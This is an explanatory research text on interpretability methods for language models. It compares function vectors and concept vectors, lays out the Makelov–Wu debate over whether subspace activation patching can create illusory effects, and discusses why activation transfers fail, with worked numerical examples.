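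In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, but these fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps heads learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider the possibility that these heads perform both operations, which would be another case of a head with several functions. Function-vector heads with low induction scores matter a great deal, which is evidence against this possibility but doesn't rule out two functions in the heads that changed.

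Adler and colleagues instead select heads by their mean-field deviation on a task's prompts. This needs no patching, and seven to ten of the ten selected heads stayed the same with different prompts.

### Vectors that depend on the prompt format

A function vector can encode information besides the task. Todd and colleagues tried 20 other templates, which varied the introductory words and the separators between examples. When the prompts contained no examples, adding the vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy on these templates from 6.2 to 40.0 percent. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) made larger changes, presenting each of seven relations between words, such as antonym and synonym, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

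In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular if one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Opiełka and colleagues therefore looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format. They ranked heads by how strongly the similarity of their outputs for two prompts correlated with whether the prompts shared a relation, and added up the outputs of the top heads to form *concept vectors*. In all four models they tested, the top five heads by this ranking included none of the top five by causal effect, and the two top-20 lists had at most four heads in common.

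They then tested both kinds of vector on prompts with examples of one relation followed by conflicting examples of translation into French. They tried to steer the model back to the first relation. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally favoured a French translation and gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of only 2 percent. The table shows what antonym vectors from each format promoted most.

| Format of the source prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
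|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | Starts of French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts transferred the format instead of the relation, so describing it as "carries the antonym task" would be accurate only for prompts that look like the ones it came from.

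This is a single example, and concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and little effect on prompts without examples. When Opiełka and colleagues moved activations between formats, they again found the function-vector heads and not the concept-vector heads, so the concept-vector heads seem to contribute little to the model's normal answers. Yet adding their combined output can steer the model. A successful transfer therefore shows that later components can use a signal, but not that they normally do.

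### Can a patch open a route the model doesn't use?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching part of an activation can create such an effect artificially. Researchers often want to move one piece of information and leave the rest of the activation alone. They choose a direction *v* of length 1 and replace only the target's value along it:

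$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}}\big)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a suitable *v* by training it until the patch changes the output as intended.

Makelov and colleagues use a small network that returns its input to illustrate the problem. For input *x*, its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit passes the input to the output. The first is *disconnected*, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is *dormant*, because it is always zero, although changing it would change the output.

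We now patch from a source with *x* = 5 into a target with *x* = 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, $v = (1/\sqrt2,\, 1/\sqrt2,\, 0)$. The source's hidden state is (5, 0, 5) and the target's is (1, 0, 1), so the values along *v* differ by $4/\sqrt2$, and the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5 because the difference in the disconnected unit has activated the dormant one. The unit that normally carries the signal still has the value 1.

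MLP blocks leave plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small, a block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They searched in an MLP block that earlier work had found unimportant, and in the residual stream just after it. They then repeated each patch using only the part of the direction that could affect the following components. For each patch, they measured how much of the correct name's lead over the wrong name it removed. A value above 100 percent means the wrong name is ahead on average.

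| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

For the residual stream, "connected" means readable by the three name-mover heads. All three patches had similar effects there, and the direction also matched the one the name movers' attention was most sensitive to. In the MLP block, patching the direction had a sizeable effect, but replacing the whole activation slightly helped the correct answer. There was also an effective direction after the block's weights were replaced with random numbers. Random weights can't have learned to communicate a name's position, so a successful patch in the trained block is weak evidence of what the block does.

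Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along disconnected directions, and that a faithful description of a distributed signal can include such variation. Their example is the direction of the third unit in the tiny network, (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only this part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject a good direction.

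That calculation leaves the connected part shorter than 1, but the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. After rescaling, the patch gives 5, and the good direction passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because its connected part lies along the same line. The tiny network therefore shows how a misleading patch can arise, but it can't validate the test for detecting one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the network's hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions.

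The second disagreement is about the size of the effect. The direction in the MLP block made the wrong name more likely than the correct one in only 4.2 percent of cases, and Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. They note that a large share of the correct name's lead can disappear while behaviour hardly changes. If the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the rest going to the other name, half of its lead is gone. However, the average lead in this experiment was about 3.5 logits, so removing 46.7 percent lowers it by roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is substantial for one component, since three such components together could reverse the answer.

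Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed which facts it output, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Training may only have found a direction that produces one particular answer, so its success doesn't show that it represents a general variable such as location. The IOI experiment avoided this problem by testing on new names and sentence templates.

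Both sides expect directions like the one in the MLP block to be common, but they disagree about what to call them. The important evidence for a claim about a component's function is the effect of patching its whole activation. If that has no effect but patching one direction does, the experiment shows that the component can influence the output, but not that it does so on ordinary prompts. Patching the whole activation could also have no effect because two signals inside the component cancel each other.

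### Why a transfer can fail

A failed transfer is evidence that moving this activation to this place isn't enough to change the operation. The model may still have a transferable representation of the operation elsewhere, for example one spread over several heads. Wu and colleagues trained a direction for the name's position separately in each head of one GPT-2 Small layer, and interchange accuracy was 0 percent for every head. For the heads' combined output, it was about 48 percent.

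The position of the patch also matters. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors in Qwen3 models work mainly when taken from the colon just before an answer. A researcher who took them from another token could wrongly conclude that the model had none. The paper also reports that function vectors did not trigger tasks without examples in Gemma 3 models, but it is unclear whether the cause was the models or the method.

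A transfer may also fail because the target prompt asks for something else. Function vectors are usually added to prompts that don't specify a task. The researcher who ran the four tests on Qwen, Llama and Mistral used a function vector as a *positive control*, to check that the procedure could detect a signal known to be there. In Qwen, the vector raised success on comparisons from 26.7 to 80.0 percent when the prompt left the task open, but it never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The failed head transfers were attempts to override an explicit request, so the increase on open-ended prompts doesn't show that the procedure could have detected a successful transfer in those tests.

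A second positive control did involve overriding a request. The researcher trained three copies of a two-layer transformer to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one copy, a direction in the residual stream encoded which operation to perform, and changing it raised the share of answers that followed the new operation from 4 to 94 percent. The best random change of the same size reached 33 percent. The other two copies did the task perfectly but had no strong signal of this kind in any one place. A network can therefore learn an operation without storing it in a form that this method can move.

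The researcher also tried two-step problems, such as (*a* + *b*) × *c*, in Qwen. A classifier could easily tell from a direction in the activations whether the first step was addition or subtraction, but changing that direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. With no successes in 32, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate extends up to 10.9 percent. For one of the two changes, this rules out a large effect of that direction at that layer. The opposite change hardly affected the model, so its failure is weaker evidence.

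The full set of transfer controls covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation. Each kind of computation was tested on 25 prompts with fixed templates, and the main tests left out MLP blocks and most groups of heads. The researcher concludes that necessity, decodability and repair don't establish a reusable operation, and leaves open whether untested components carry one.
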